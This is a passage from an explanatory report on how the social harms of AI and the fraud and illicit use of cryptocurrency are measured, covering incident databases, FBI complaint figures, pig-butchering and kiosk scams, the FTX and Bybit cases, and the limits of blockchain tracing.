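# AI's social harms compared with cryptocurrency's record of fraud and illicit use

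## What is being compared, and how a harm gets counted

Cryptocurrency and artificial intelligence have both spread quickly among the public, and people have come to harm through both. Cryptocurrency's harms are usually measured in dollars. Police agencies add up what victims lost, and companies that trace transactions add up what criminals received, so most newspaper readers have seen an annual total for crypto crime in the billions. People debating whether AI resembles crypto naturally want a similar total for AI. What would that total count, and would its dollars mean the same thing?

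Some AI harms are thefts, which are easy to count in dollars, but a false accusation or a death has no obvious dollar value. The comparison also depends on how people calculate the totals, which is less straightforward than the headlines suggest.

### The two technologies

A crypto asset is a digital token, such as bitcoin, whose ownership is recorded on a shared ledger called a blockchain. Many computers hold copies of the ledger and must agree on each new entry, so no single bank keeps the master copy. The ledger lists tokens under addresses, which are strings of letters and numbers that work roughly like account numbers, except that anyone can create one without showing identification, and one person can have thousands. Whoever holds the secret key to an address can send its tokens elsewhere. On the major blockchains, anyone can look up which address paid which, how much, and when, but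 not who owns the addresses. Investigators have to identify the owners from other evidence, a step known as attribution.

Bitcoin's price swings widely, which makes it awkward to be paid in. A stablecoin is a crypto asset designed to hold a steady value. Issuers often peg it to a currency like the US dollar, as the anti-corruption group Transparency International U.S. (2026) explains. One dollar-pegged token should always be worth about a dollar.

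"AI system" here means software that developers produce by machine learning, which involves having a program adjust itself to fit large numbers of examples instead of writing every rule by hand. Chatbots, image and voice generators, driving systems and models that score people for risk all qualify. Other definitions are wider. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a news-based tracker of AI incidents. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* covers any machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce predictions, content, recommendations or decisions. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026), which sets the rules for a separate public collection of reported AI harms, also includes the interfaces, human operators and workflows around a model. Under a wider definition, more events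 qualify even if the technology has not changed.

### Four roles in a harm

To say that crypto or AI "was involved" in a harm says very little. Each technology can play at least four different roles.

The technology can be the means of payment, as when a gang locks a dental clinic's files and demands a ransom in bitcoin, though crypto played no part in the break-in. It can be the tool of deception, as when a swindler generates a video of a famous surgeon recommending a worthless pill. It can be the thing sold on false promises. For example, a promoter sells a new token by claiming that an AI trading program will double its price in a month, but the program doesn't exist and the promoter soon disappears. The technology can also be the source of the harmful act or words, as when a parent asks a chatbot about a local schoolteacher and it makes up a conviction for theft.

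Crypto is usually the payment or the thing sold, and AI is usually the tool or the source of the harm, but there are exceptions. A bug in a crypto lending program can wipe out savings without any criminal taking part, which makes crypto the source. When a promoter sells an AI trading program that doesn't exist, AI is the thing sold.

The roles matter because blame falls differently in each. Atherton and McGregor separate misuse, where a person uses a system to do harm, from failure, where the system does something contrary to its task or to what people could reasonably expect of it. A faked video in a scam can be misuse even if the generator worked as its makers intended. The schoolteacher could have been harmed without anyone intending it. The scam involving the imaginary trading program would be included in a fraud total, but it would normally be left out of the AI Incident Database because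 the guide sets a presumption against including stories in which AI is only a label.

### Four questions to ask of any tally

In a hypothetical case, a scammer clones a man's voice from a video the man had posted, then calls his mother, a retired bookkeeper. Posing as her son, the scammer says he has been arrested and needs bail money within the hour. He talks her through buying $10,000 in stablecoins at an online exchange and sending them to an address he reads out. She discovers the fraud that evening, when her son calls.

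Several organisations might now include her in their totals. To interpret any of these totals, a reader needs to know the unit being counted, the criteria for including a case, who reports it, and what would have happened otherwise.

A loss is money that a victim no longer has because of a fraud or theft. An illicit flow is value that arrives at addresses tied to crime or sanctions, whether or not a victim lost it. Both are $10,000 in the bookkeeper's case, but if a weapons maker under sanctions pays a willing supplier $10,000 in the same stablecoin, the flow is $10,000 and the loss is zero. Flows can also be double counted. If the caller's gang passes her money through three of its own addresses, a tally of every arrival will show $30,000, so the people who compile it need a rule about which arrivals count.

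The other common units are complaints, incidents, lawsuits and deaths. A count of complaints is not a count of people, because some people file more than once, as the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) notes of its internet crime complaint centre. An incident can involve one victim or many. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) found that some entries in the AI Incident Database cover hundreds of instances of a harm and others a single one. A lawsuit is a claim until a court rules on it. Deaths are a clear enough unit, but people dispute what caused them. The schoolteacher appears in no dollar total because nobody put a price on the damage, which does not mean the damage was zero.

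The FBI's centre gives each complaint one crime type and adds a label, called a descriptor, to any complaint that mentions cryptocurrency or AI. The AI Incident Database is stricter. Its editors ask whether the harm would probably have happened in substantially the same way without the AI system. The OECD's *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) requires that the development, use or malfunction of an AI system lead "directly or indirectly" to harm. It counts misuse as use and financial harm as harm to property. The bookkeeper's case meets all three tests.

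The definitions disagree if the story changes slightly. Suppose a bank clerk grows suspicious and stops her transfer to the exchange, so she loses nothing and no stablecoin moves. Atherton and McGregor would still include the event as a near harm, because someone outside the system prevented an imminent loss. They usually would not include it if the voice generator's own safeguards had refused to make the clone. Under the OECD definitions, the same call is a hazard, which is a separate category from an incident. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) counts both harms and near misses as incidents, and notes that no consensus definition had emerged by July 2025. Two databases can therefore publish different counts of "AI incidents" without either being wrong.

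Each count depends on who reports the harm. Fraud totals start with victims, who may be too ashamed to come forward or may never learn that the voice they heard was synthetic. Cryptocurrency flow totals come from tracing companies, which see every transfer but can count only those at addresses they have identified. Incident databases rely heavily on journalists. The OECD monitor draws on reputable international news outlets, so it might miss a story that ran only in a local paper. If it did include the story and reporters returned to it months later, when the case went to trial, the monitor would probably treat the new articles as a separate event, because it stops adding articles to an event after four days.

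Relying on news also favours acute, legally visible and alarming events, according to *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of AI incidents that affected children. The study notes that dependence and slow emotional damage rarely produce a single event to report. Every case in its collection is told by a journalist, litigant, regulator or platform rather than by the child. Atherton and McGregor describe their database's records as publicly documented allegations, which the editors do not independently adjudicate.

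This one incident produces five entries if the bookkeeper mentions both the voice and the stablecoins in a complaint to the FBI, a newspaper covers her story, and a tracing company links the address to the gang.

| Tally | Unit | What puts her case in | Who supplies it | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud total | Loss | She reports that a caller tricked her out of money | The victim | $10,000 |
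| Crypto total, from complaints | Loss | Her complaint mentions stablecoins | The victim | $10,000 |
| AI total, from complaints | Loss | Her complaint mentions a cloned voice | The victim | $10,000 |
| Illicit-flow total | Flow | Analysts tie the receiving address to the gang | A tracing company | $10,000 |
| AI incident database | Incident | Editors judge that the clone helped cause the harm | A journalist, then an editor | 1 |

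Each entry is correct, but adding the four dollar figures together would give $40,000 for a woman who lost $10,000. Subtracting the AI total from the crypto total to see which technology did more harm would also mislead, because both totals include her loss.

### Lower bounds and denominators

Most of these totals are lower bounds because they leave out cases that nobody has identified. In *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025), the tracing company Chainalysis counts only value received by the illicit addresses it has found so far. It expects each year's figure to rise as it finds more addresses and adds their past activity. If analysts took two years to tie the bookkeeper's $10,000 to the gang, they would then add it to the total for the year she sent it. The newest year in such a series is always the least complete, so an apparent fall in that year may not be real.

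Increases need to be interpreted with the same care. TRM Labs' *Crypto crime* (2026) attributes a jump in sanctions-linked volumes partly to governments sanctioning more large entities and to the company's own improved attribution, as well as to more evasion.

Mengesha and colleagues also treat the count in an incident database as a minimum for the true harm. That is right if the recorded cases are genuine, but some cases in a database of allegations may not be. Comparing crypto with AI is harder still, because two minimums don't show which harm is larger. If one harm comes to at least 50 and another to at least 5, the second could still be larger, since its count may be low only because fewer people were looking.

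A denominator is the amount of use or exposure against which harm is measured. Mengesha and colleagues argue that without one, a raw count of incidents mixes up how readily people report, how much they use the systems, and how often use leads to harm. They propose dividing harm by exposure in each period and comparing the results. Suppose a city's driverless taxis have 100 crashes in a million rides one year and 200 crashes in four million rides the next. Crashes have doubled, but the rate has halved, from 100 per million rides to 50. An honest account has to include both the higher total and the lower rate.

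*AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (2026) takes its denominator for vehicles, autonomous miles driven, from California's motor vehicle records. Its denominator for deepfakes is much less reliable, because it estimates how many people have the tools from the "stars" that users give to the relevant projects on GitHub, a code-sharing site. Denominators for deliberate harms are even harder to find, because attackers don't disclose their attempts and failed ones mostly go unreported. The right denominator for the bookkeeper's case would be the number of cloned-voice calls that people received, which nobody knows. The number of people who own a telephone is easy to find, but it doesn't measure how many of these calls they received.

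Crypto's illicit share also depends on the denominator. The ledger records every transfer, including those between two addresses with the same owner. If $100 of transfers includes $1 of illicit flow and $60 that people moved between their own wallets, the illicit share is 1% of all transfers but 2.5% of the $40 that changed hands. In *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record*, TRM Labs announced a narrower denominator, limited to what it regards as economically meaningful activity. Shares calculated before and after such a change are not comparable.

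### What would have happened otherwise

The last of the four questions, what would have happened without the technology (the counterfactual), is the hardest to answer from any record. Without the cloned voice, the caller could still have sobbed over a bad phone line and relied on the bookkeeper's fear to convince her, as swindlers did with parents and grandparents before voice cloning existed. He could also have asked for a bank transfer instead of stablecoins, though her bank might have managed to recall it.

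To illustrate with made-up odds, suppose that one in five people who fall for the cloned call would have fallen for the plain one too. Then the clone accounts for $8,000 of the average $10,000 loss. If banks would have recovered half of the money had it been sent by bank transfer, the stablecoins account for $5,000. The two contributions add up to $13,000, more than she lost, because part of the loss needed both technologies and each calculation counts that part in full. So even with perfect information, "harm due to AI" and "harm due to crypto" need not add up to the total harm.

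The AI Incident Database's test is also counterfactual, but modest. It concerns whether this particular event would have happened in much the same way without the AI system. Even in a case that passes, the same woman could have lost the same sum to a different trick had the system not been involved. Atherton and McGregor therefore warn editors that an implicated system need not be the sole or dominant cause.

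Across a whole society, a technology can also prevent more harm than it causes. Mengesha and colleagues ask analysts to consider net harm, which is the harm linked to AI minus the harm it prevented by displacing something else. For a driverless taxi, that means subtracting the crashes human drivers would have had over the same miles, which analysts can estimate from crash records. There are no comparable records for estimating how many scam calls made with a cloned voice would have failed with an ordinary one.

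## Crypto fraud: how the scams work and what victims lose

Most of the money that people report losing through crypto goes to scammers who befriend strangers online, spend weeks winning their trust, and persuade them to put their savings into a fake trading platform. The Chinese criminals who developed the scheme called it *sha zhu pan*, or pig butchering, because they fatten the victim with attention and false profits before taking everything. Interpol prefers "romance baiting" because the older name may shame victims out of reporting the crime.

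### Pig butchering, step by step

The scam starts with a text, or a message on WhatsApp, a dating app or social media, that looks like a wrong number or a casual hello. Griffin and Mei, who traced scam payments across the blockchain in *How Do Crypto Flows Finance Slavery?*, report that scammers look for people who are lonely, are going through something like an illness or a divorce, and have enough money to be worth the effort. The friendship or romance often lasts for months before the scammer mentions investing.

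After gaining the victim's trust, the scammer mentions a talent for crypto trading and suggests opening an account at a well-known exchange, a business that swaps ordinary money for crypto. The exchange is real, so the victim can look up its reputation, and the first purchase goes through normally. The scammer then recommends a second platform with supposedly better returns and supplies an address to send the crypto to. This platform is only a website, and the scammer owns the address. The money is gone as soon as the victim sends it, although the website shows a balance that keeps growing.

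Next, the scammer encourages the victim to withdraw a small profit, and real money arrives in the victim's account at the real exchange. Griffin and Mei call this an inducement payment. They found that between 2021 and 2023, scam networks sent about 98,700 payments a year of less than $10,000 each to accounts at exchanges, often in round sums such as $100, $200 or $500. The ledger doesn't record why the payments were sent, but the amounts fit what victims describe.

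The successful withdrawal persuades the victim to send much more. Some victims empty their retirement accounts, borrow from relatives or take out another mortgage. According to the FBI, the scammers also offer victims loans to "invest". FBI agents stopped one man from cashing out $750,000 of retirement savings and one woman from selling her house to invest $500,000.

When the victim asks for the money back, the scammers demand taxes or fees on the imaginary profits. A victim who believes that $400,000 is waiting may well pay another $40,000 to release it. *An Explorative Study of Pig Butchering Scams* (Acharya and Holz, 2024) describes a similar ending in accounts gathered from social media posts, abuse reports and news stories. Withdrawals work until the victim sends a large sum or can send no more. They then fail, supposedly because of a technical fault, or the site disappears. Losses in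 these accounts total roughly $521 million, but people chose to tell these stories, so the total is weak evidence of what a typical victim loses.

After the initial theft, someone posing as a law firm, a recovery company or a government official often contacts the victim and offers to get the money back for a fee. Some have impersonated the FBI's complaint centre. By then the victim is desperate and has already shown they are willing to pay.

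One of the victims in Griffin and Mei's study was a man of about 60 who had taken his pension as an early lump sum. With an online friend coaching him, he moved money from Coinbase, a large American exchange, to a fake one. He sent about $70,000 in bitcoin, $25,000 in ether (another widely traded token) and $370,000 in a dollar stablecoin, and lost all of his retirement savings.

### What crypto adds to the scam

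Most of these steps would work without crypto. Swindlers used to court lonely people by letter, and a fake website can display imaginary shares or gold as easily as bitcoin. The small withdrawal could arrive by bank transfer. But crypto makes the sales pitch easier, because many victims have heard that people got rich from it and have too little experience to recognise a fake platform. In these scams, crypto is both the means of payment and the thing sold on false promises.

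Crypto matters most when the large deposits leave the victim's account. The recipient of a crypto transfer owns the tokens almost at once, while a bank or wire transfer can stay pending for a day or two, according to the US Treasury's financial crimes unit (FinCEN, 2025). Most blockchains have no central authority that could easily reverse a payment. Crypto is also cheap to send across borders. Griffin and Mei put the scammers' transaction costs at about 33 cents per $100, excluding the cost of getting in and out of exchanges. They cite research that put the cost of smuggling euro banknotes from Europe to Colombia at 7% to 16%.

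It is less clear how much the difficulty of reversing a payment matters in a scam this slow. In 2025 the FBI, working mainly through banks, froze 58% of the $1.16 billion in stolen money it tried to freeze across 3,900 cases. That process depends on quick complaints, but a pig butchering victim may suspect nothing for months, by which time a bank would probably have struggled to recover the money too. Paying in stablecoins was a bigger disadvantage for the bookkeeper who discovered the fraud the same evening, when a bank might still have frozen the payment.

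A more important advantage for these scammers may be that no bank can close a crypto address. Half of the Ethereum scam addresses that Griffin and Mei studied stayed active for at least 79 days, and many handled dozens of payments. A criminal using bank accounts would have to keep opening new ones as banks closed the old ones.

Burns Koven (2026), in *Written Testimony of Jacqueline Burns Koven*, told a US Senate committee that crypto should put fraudsters at a disadvantage, because investigators can trace many tokens and freeze some of them. She works for Chainalysis, which sells tracing software, but her argument has merit. One payment can lead investigators to hundreds of other victims, and the companies that issue the largest stablecoins can freeze those coins. But investigators have to act before the scammers move the money. In the network that took the 60-year-old's savings, many payments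 from the big exchanges reached a shared collecting address within twelve hours.

Large frauds also happen without crypto. In business email compromise, a criminal impersonates an executive or supplier and tricks a company into sending money. The FBI recorded $3.05 billion in such losses in 2025, and less than 3% of that came from complaints that mentioned crypto. Other scammers send a courier to the victim's door to collect cash or gold. About 725 people reported courier scams and lost $311.8 million, or roughly $430,000 each. The FBI received more than 61,000 complaints about crypto investment fraud in the same year. The scams differ in other ways, but a gang can collect from far more people when it doesn't have to send a courier to each one.

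### Crypto kiosks

A crypto kiosk looks like a cash machine and usually stands in a convenience store, petrol station or supermarket. The customer gives some identification, which may be only a phone number, and scans a QR code containing the address that will receive the crypto. The customer then inserts cash, and the machine sends the crypto.

Scammers use crypto kiosks to reach people who have never owned crypto. In the most common version, FinCEN says, a caller claims to work for a well-known technology company and warns of a virus on the victim's computer. Other callers claim to be from a bank or a government agency. The caller tells the victim to withdraw cash and put it into a kiosk. Kiosk fees run from 7% to 20%, which scammers accept because the money arrives quickly. Police have told FinCEN that some scammers sent victims to particular kiosks, sometimes in another state, probably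 to avoid operators with stricter checks.

The FBI received 13,460 complaints about cryptocurrency kiosks in 2025. Losses totaled $389 million, up 58% from the year before. People aged 60 and over lost about two thirds of the money.

Evidence about crypto kiosk operators suggests that scams were a large part of their business. Iowa's attorney general sued Bitcoin Depot, the largest operator, in 2025. ICIJ's *Massachusetts sues Bitcoin Depot* reports that, according to an analysis in that case, over half of the company's Iowa payments in the almost three years up to July 2024 looked like scams. *AG Campbell Sues Bitcoin Kiosk Operator For Facilitating Crypto Scams* (2026) makes a similar allegation about the company's kiosk revenue, based on data the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office obtained. Both are plaintiffs' claims, but the two states reached similar shares and did not have to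 rely on victims coming forward.

Bitcoin Depot, which operated cryptocurrency ATMs, filed for bankruptcy in 2026, and its chief executive blamed a hostile regulatory environment, according to Money. By then Indiana, Minnesota and Tennessee had banned the machines. In July the Alaska Attorney General's Office told residents who had been scammed using the company's machines that they might recover some of their losses through the bankruptcy court (*Alaskan Consumers Who Were Scammed Using a Bitcoin Depot May Be Eligible*, 2026).

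### Thefts from exchanges, and fraud by them

Hackers who break into an exchange can steal more in minutes than a scam gang takes in a year. On or about February 21, 2025, hackers stole roughly $1.5 billion in crypto from Bybit. They had tampered with the software that Bybit's staff used to approve transfers, so the staff approved what looked like a routine payment and gave the hackers control of a wallet. The FBI's *North Korea Responsible for $1.5 Billion Bybit Hack* (2025) blamed North Korean hackers. Within days, the hackers had converted some of the stolen crypto into bitcoin and other tokens and spread it across thousands of addresses. The FBI published about fifty of the addresses and asked companies to block them.

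US senators Warren and Reed cite an estimate that North Korea stole $3 billion in crypto between 2017 and 2023. The Bybit theft equaled half that amount in one day. Bybit borrowed and bought tokens to replace the stolen ones and continued to process withdrawals, so the company bore the loss instead of its depositors.

At FTX, the people running the exchange took customers' money. Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX in 2019 and also controlled a trading firm called Alameda Research. FTX's software let Alameda run its balance far below zero and exempted it from the rules that closed out other traders' losing positions, so Alameda could draw on deposits that customers thought FTX was holding for them. Alameda used the money to repay its lenders, and some of it went to investments, property and political donations.

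Alameda's apparent wealth included a large holding of FTT, a token that FTX had created. FTT was valuable only while people had confidence in FTX. In November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported how heavily Alameda depended on FTT. The token's price fell, customers rushed to withdraw, and FTX could not pay them. It filed for bankruptcy nine days after the article appeared. A New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later. In March 2024 the judge put the losses at $8 billion for customers, $1.7 billion for investors and $1.3 billion for Alameda's lenders, and sentenced him to 25 years in prison.

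Even the $8 billion figure depends on the date used to value it. Under the bankruptcy plan that a court approved in October 2024, most customers were to receive about 118% of what FTX owed them, valued at November 2022 prices. A customer who had kept one bitcoin at FTX had a claim of about $16,900 and could expect roughly $20,000. But a bitcoin cost more than $60,000 by October 2024, so that payment would buy back only about a third of one.

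Stockbrokers and banks misused deposits long before crypto existed. FTX's public ledger entries did not protect its customers, because the balances they saw came from the company's private database.

### What victims reported in 2025

The FBI's complaint centre publishes the most detailed count of what victims lose. The rows below overlap, so adding them would count some cases more than once. For example, a 70-year-old who fell for an investment scam and then a recovery scam could appear in every row except the one for kiosks.

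| FBI complaints, 2025 | Complaints | Reported losses | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All internet crime | 1,008,597 | $20.877 billion | $20,699 |
| Any mention of cryptocurrency | 181,565 | $11.366 billion | $62,604 |
| Crypto investment fraud | 61,559 | $7.2 billion | about $117,000 |
| Crypto recovery scams | 10,516 | $1.4 billion | about $133,000 |
| Crypto kiosks | 13,460 | $389 million | about $29,000 |
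| Crypto, victims aged 60 and over | 44,555 | $4.4 billion | about $99,000 |

Complaints that mentioned crypto accounted for 18% of all complaints but 54% of losses. Crypto did not necessarily cause those losses, since a complaint only has to mention it to be counted. The link is strongest for investment fraud, where complaints that mentioned crypto accounted for about 84% of the FBI's total of $8.6 billion in losses.

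The average loss of $62,604 isn't typical either. Nearly 24,000 of the crypto complaints concern extortion, such as threats to publish intimate pictures unless the victim pays in bitcoin, and the average loss in those cases is less than $3,000. The average for investment fraud is about forty times as much. About 18,600 people, a tenth of those who complained, lost more than $100,000 each.

The FBI warns that the recovery scam figure may include losses from the earlier scam. For example, a man might lose $300,000 on a fake platform in May and pay a fake law firm $8,000 in September. If his complaint describes both, the recovery scam may appear to have cost him $308,000. That probably explains why the average loss in this row is higher than the average for investment fraud. The $1.4 billion is therefore closer to the total losses of people whom recovery scammers approached than to the amount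 those scammers took.

People aged 60 and over lost $4.43 billion according to one chart in the FBI's report and $4.35 billion according to a table in the same report. Either figure is a little under 40% of all crypto losses. However, complainants don't have to give their age, and complaints that omit it account for about $2 billion of the losses. Among people who did give an age, those aged 60 and over lost nearly half of the money.

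Neither exchange case fits into this total. FTX collapsed in 2022, and the Bybit theft exceeds the losses in every FBI crypto category for 2025 except investment fraud, which is a different crime. A year's complaints mostly concern individuals and ordinary businesses.

### Complaints compared with the ledger

Chainalysis instead estimates what scammers received. Burns Koven told the Senate committee that the company had identified at least $14 billion in crypto going to scams worldwide in 2025, and that it expected the figure to pass $17 billion as it found more scam addresses. A heading in her testimony presents the projected $17 billion as the amount already stolen.

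The forecast is reasonable given how Chainalysis revised its estimate for the year before. It first put 2024 receipts at $9.9 billion and later raised that to $12 billion, as PYMNTS reported in *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025* (2026). A similar revision would turn $14 billion into $17 billion and raise the growth rate, because the 17% in the headline compares a first estimate for 2025 with a revised one for 2024. Comparing the two first estimates gives growth of about 41%.

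Estimates for earlier years have changed even more. Griffin and Mei cite a 2024 Chainalysis report that put scam receipts for 2023 at $4.6 billion, whereas Burns Koven testified that receipts had exceeded $12 billion in each of the past five years. Changes in what Chainalysis counts as a scam may explain some of the difference, but a reader who relied on the first figure would have greatly underestimated scam receipts.

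The $11.4 billion in losses reported to the FBI and Chainalysis's worldwide estimate of $14 billion cover different things. Suppose a man in Ohio wires $50,000 to a scammer's bank account, sends another $20,000 in crypto, and reports both. The FBI can count all $70,000 under its cryptocurrency label. Chainalysis can count only the $20,000, and only if it has identified the scammer's crypto address. If a woman in Brazil sends $20,000 to the same address and tells nobody, Chainalysis can count her loss but the FBI can't. The FBI's figure also includes losses from extortion and data breaches.

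These differences probably don't explain everything. Crypto investment fraud alone accounts for $7.2 billion of reported losses, mostly American, and many victims never report. All the other victims in the world probably lost more than another $7 billion or so, so $14 billion is probably well below the true figure.

Griffin and Mei's tracing supports the same conclusion. They followed money from addresses that victims had reported through up to five transfers, stopping at any exchange or very busy address. They then looked for other large exchange accounts that appeared to belong to the same people. About $27.8 billion a year flowed into these accounts between 2021 and 2023, though the estimate ranged from $16.9 billion to $33.8 billion depending on the tracing rules. These figures don't measure victims' losses, because money that passes through two exchanges counts twice and some of it may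 come from other crimes. On the other hand, the study missed unreported scams and left out Tron, a blockchain popular in Southeast Asia.

Griffin's study gives a smaller figure, $5.6 billion a year leaving exchanges that Americans can use, as a lower bound for Western victims. This is much closer to the losses in complaints to the FBI. Griffin owns a firm that is paid to trace and recover crypto, so he, like Chainalysis, has a commercial interest in the subject, but the study explains its method in far more detail than Chainalysis does.

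### What the loss totals leave out

Nobody knows how many victims never report their losses. Griffin and Mei cite research finding that only 3% of consumer fraud victims complain to a government agency. Someone who has lost a house is probably much more likely to complain than someone who has lost $50, so dividing the FBI's $11.4 billion by 3%, which gives $380 billion, would probably overstate the true loss. Other victims can't report the fraud because they haven't discovered it yet. In Operation Level Up, FBI agents contact people who appear to be in the middle of a crypto investment scam. Of the 3,780 victims they notified in 2025, 78% were unaware of the scam.

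Many of the people sending the messages are victims too. Gangs in Cambodia, Myanmar and neighbouring countries advertise well-paid jobs, take the recruits' passports and force them to work twelve hours a day or more in walled compounds. The UN's human rights office estimated in 2023 that at least 120,000 people in Myanmar and 100,000 in Cambodia were being held this way. The Global Anti-Scam Organization, a victims' group, has put the figure for Southeast Asia as high as 500,000. These are rough estimates of a hidden population, and some compound workers, especially senior ones, are there by choice.

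Chainalysis has traced a ransom payment by a captive at KK Park, a compound in Myanmar, to a wallet that also held hundreds of millions of dollars from scams. The ransom adds little to a total of illicit crypto flows, and such a total doesn't measure the harm of captivity. Scam centres also operate outside Southeast Asia. In April 2026 police in Dubai arrested 275 people in a crackdown that dismantled at least nine centres, according to the IRS's *Coordinated takedown of scam centers leads to at least 276 arrests* (2026). One more person was arrested in Thailand.

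Some criminals use force instead of deception. Anyone who can make a crypto holder reveal a secret key can empty the wallet immediately. In January 2025 kidnappers in France seized David Balland, a co-founder of the crypto wallet company Ledger, cut off one of his fingers and demanded a ransom in crypto before police freed him. No official count of these attacks exists. The FBI's complaint centre has no category for robbery or kidnapping, and its 210 crypto complaints about threats of violence do not count such attacks. The best public record is a list kept by Jameson Lopp, a bitcoin security specialist, which has more than 200 attacks going back to 2014. It relies heavily on news reports, so it may miss victims who avoid publicity for fear of being attacked again.

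Suicides are the hardest to count. No agency publishes a total, partly because a death certificate that records a suicide need not mention a fraud. FBI agents referred 38 of the people they notified in 2025, about one in a hundred, to specialists for suicide intervention, and stayed in contact with some of them until local police arrived. The referrals show how serious the danger is, but they don't measure deaths, and they cover only people the FBI managed to reach. Individual deaths become known when families speak out. In 2024, the family of an 82-year-old American man told CNN that he had killed himself after losing his savings to one of these scams.

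## Illicit use of crypto: what the public ledger can and cannot show

Tracing companies can count payments that victims never report, because the payments are already on the blockchain. They also count payments in which nobody was robbed or defrauded. In 2025 sanctioned entities, most of them linked to Russia, received more crypto than all the scammers, thieves and drug sellers that the companies had identified combined. This is the main reason the companies' totals are so much larger than victims' reported losses.

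### From one address to a total

An estimate of illicit use starts with an address that analysts can tie to a crime or a sanctioned owner. The address may come from a court file, a police seizure or a victim's complaint. Some analysts also make test payments. Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš (2019), in *Sex, drugs, and bitcoin*, describe a public database called Wallet Explorer, whose operators label some services by sending them a little bitcoin and seeing which larger wallet the receiving address belongs to.

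Next, analysts look for other addresses with the same owner. A bitcoin payment can draw on several addresses, and the sender needs the secret key to each. Suppose one payment comes from addresses A and B, and a later one comes from B and C. The same person probably controls all three, although A and C never appear together. If police find A in a drug seller's records, analysts can label B and C as the seller's too. They then add up everything the three addresses received from other people.

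This rule, the multi-input heuristic, is much less useful for stablecoins, which made up 63% of illicit volume in 2024 according to *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report*. On Ethereum and Tron, the networks that carry most stablecoins, an ordinary transfer has only one sending address. Analysts need other clues, such as several addresses whose funds are regularly sent to the same wallet.

Even for bitcoin, the rule makes serious mistakes. Müller, Elsner and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Is the Multi-Input Heuristic for Bitcoin Address Clustering*, tested it against lists of addresses that European crypto companies had to give the authorities. Among the listed addresses alone, the rule never merged two companies' addresses, and it recovered 71% of the pairs that belonged together, but one large company accounted for most of that success. When they examined the full groups, including addresses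 on nobody's list, precision fell to 0.36 and recall to 0.44 (1 is perfect), meaning that the groups included many addresses that didn't belong to the company and missed many that did. For some companies the rule failed almost completely.

Foley and colleagues chose the same rule because they expected it to miss some of a user's addresses far more often than it grouped addresses belonging to different users. The low precision in the newer test casts doubt on that expectation.

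Commercial labels did better in a different test. *Ghost Clusters* (Lubbertsen, van Eeten and van Wegberg, 2025) compared Chainalysis's labels with the records of three criminal services that police had seized. Fewer than 0.5% of the labels were false positives, but coverage varied widely. According to the summary in *Crypto crime, caveats & clarity* (Marrinan, 2026), Chainalysis had identified 95% of the addresses at Wall Street Market and 79% at Hansa Market, both drug markets, but only 25% at BestMixer, which pooled customers' coins to hide where they came from.

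The BestMixer result does not show that the true total is four times the published one. Three services are a small sample, addresses hold very different amounts, and BestMixer's business was avoiding this kind of tracing. Lubbertsen and colleagues added a second tracing company to the comparison and found the results hard to generalise.

### Crimes the ledger doesn't reveal

Totals for illicit crypto use have gaps besides missing addresses. If a cocaine dealer sells for cash and later buys $50,000 of stablecoins, the purchase looks like anyone else's on the ledger. Chainalysis generally leaves such money out of its totals unless it has outside confirmation, and TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) excludes proceeds that began as ordinary currency. Chainalysis also leaves out Monero, a token that hides payment details and has become more important in online drug markets, and TRM covers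 only five blockchains.

Outside confirmation of a crime can greatly change an estimate of illicit crypto use. After a jury convicted FTX's founder, Chainalysis added $8.7 billion in creditors' claims to its estimate for 2022. The payments were already on the blockchain, but they did not show that FTX was misusing its customers' money.

The tracing company Chainalysis now includes suspected addresses in its totals for some crimes, with confidence levels from "likely" to "almost certain". The totals therefore don't quite fit the argument of Marrinan, a consultant, that tracing companies publish only what they can prove to a standard above 99% because their police customers need evidence for court. The figures are still probably too low, since so much is missing, but they aren't a strict minimum.

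### The 2025 totals

TRM and Chainalysis both reported record totals for 2025, which differed by less than 3%. The table combines TRM's report with press accounts of Chainalysis's report.

| 2025 estimate | Chainalysis | TRM Labs |
|---|---|---|
| Received by illicit addresses | at least $154 billion | $158 billion |
| Increase from 2024 | 162% | nearly 145% |
| Received by sanctioned entities | at least $104 billion | $93 billion |
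| Linked to the A7A5 token | $93.3 billion | $72 billion |
| Received by scams | at least $14 billion | about $35 billion |
| Share of attributed volume | under 1% | 1.2%, down from 1.3% |

The Chainalysis and TRM totals are close partly by coincidence. Chainalysis has a larger figure for sanctions and TRM has a much larger one for scams, so the differences roughly cancel out.

Sanctioned entities account for almost all of the growth in crypto crime in 2025. Crowdfund Insider's *Sanctions Evasion by States Drove Crypto Crime with Nearly 700% YoY Jump* (2026) cites Chainalysis's figure of $104 billion received by sanctioned entities, up 694%, which implies about $13 billion in 2024. Without them, the total rose from roughly $45 billion to $50 billion, or about a tenth. Bitcoin Magazine's *Crypto Crime Soared to $154 Billion in 2025* correctly reports that 2025 was a record year even without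 sanctioned entities. But it mistakenly says they accounted for 694% of the growth in crypto crime, when 694% is the growth in their own receipts.

### What A7A5 adds to the count

A7A5 is a stablecoin pegged to the Russian rouble. It belongs to the network around A7, a payments platform that TRM describes as backed by the Kremlin. Sanctions have cut many Russian companies off from banks that deal in dollars, so those that want foreign parts need another way to pay. According to TRM, the network's members use A7A5 to settle with one another and with trading partners, while Tether's dollar stablecoin, USDT, remains the usual choice for cross-border payments.

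TRM traced $1.31 million from Garantex, a sanctioned Russian exchange, to a Chinese freight company that agreed to ship missile navigation components to Russia. The payment involved no theft, and its size is a poor guide to the damage the missiles might do.

Much of the other activity may be more ordinary. TRM warns that A7A5's volume includes state-linked trade as well as sanctions evasion. It also estimates that about 34% of the token's trading was probably fake, with automated accounts passing tokens in circles to make the market look busy. If TRM's $72 billion includes those trades in the same proportion, about $24 billion of it was not real payments. TRM describes the $39 billion linked to A7's own wallets as additional to the $72 billion, but the two add up to $111 billion, which is more than the $93 billion it gives for all sanctioned entities, so the categories must overlap or follow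 different rules.

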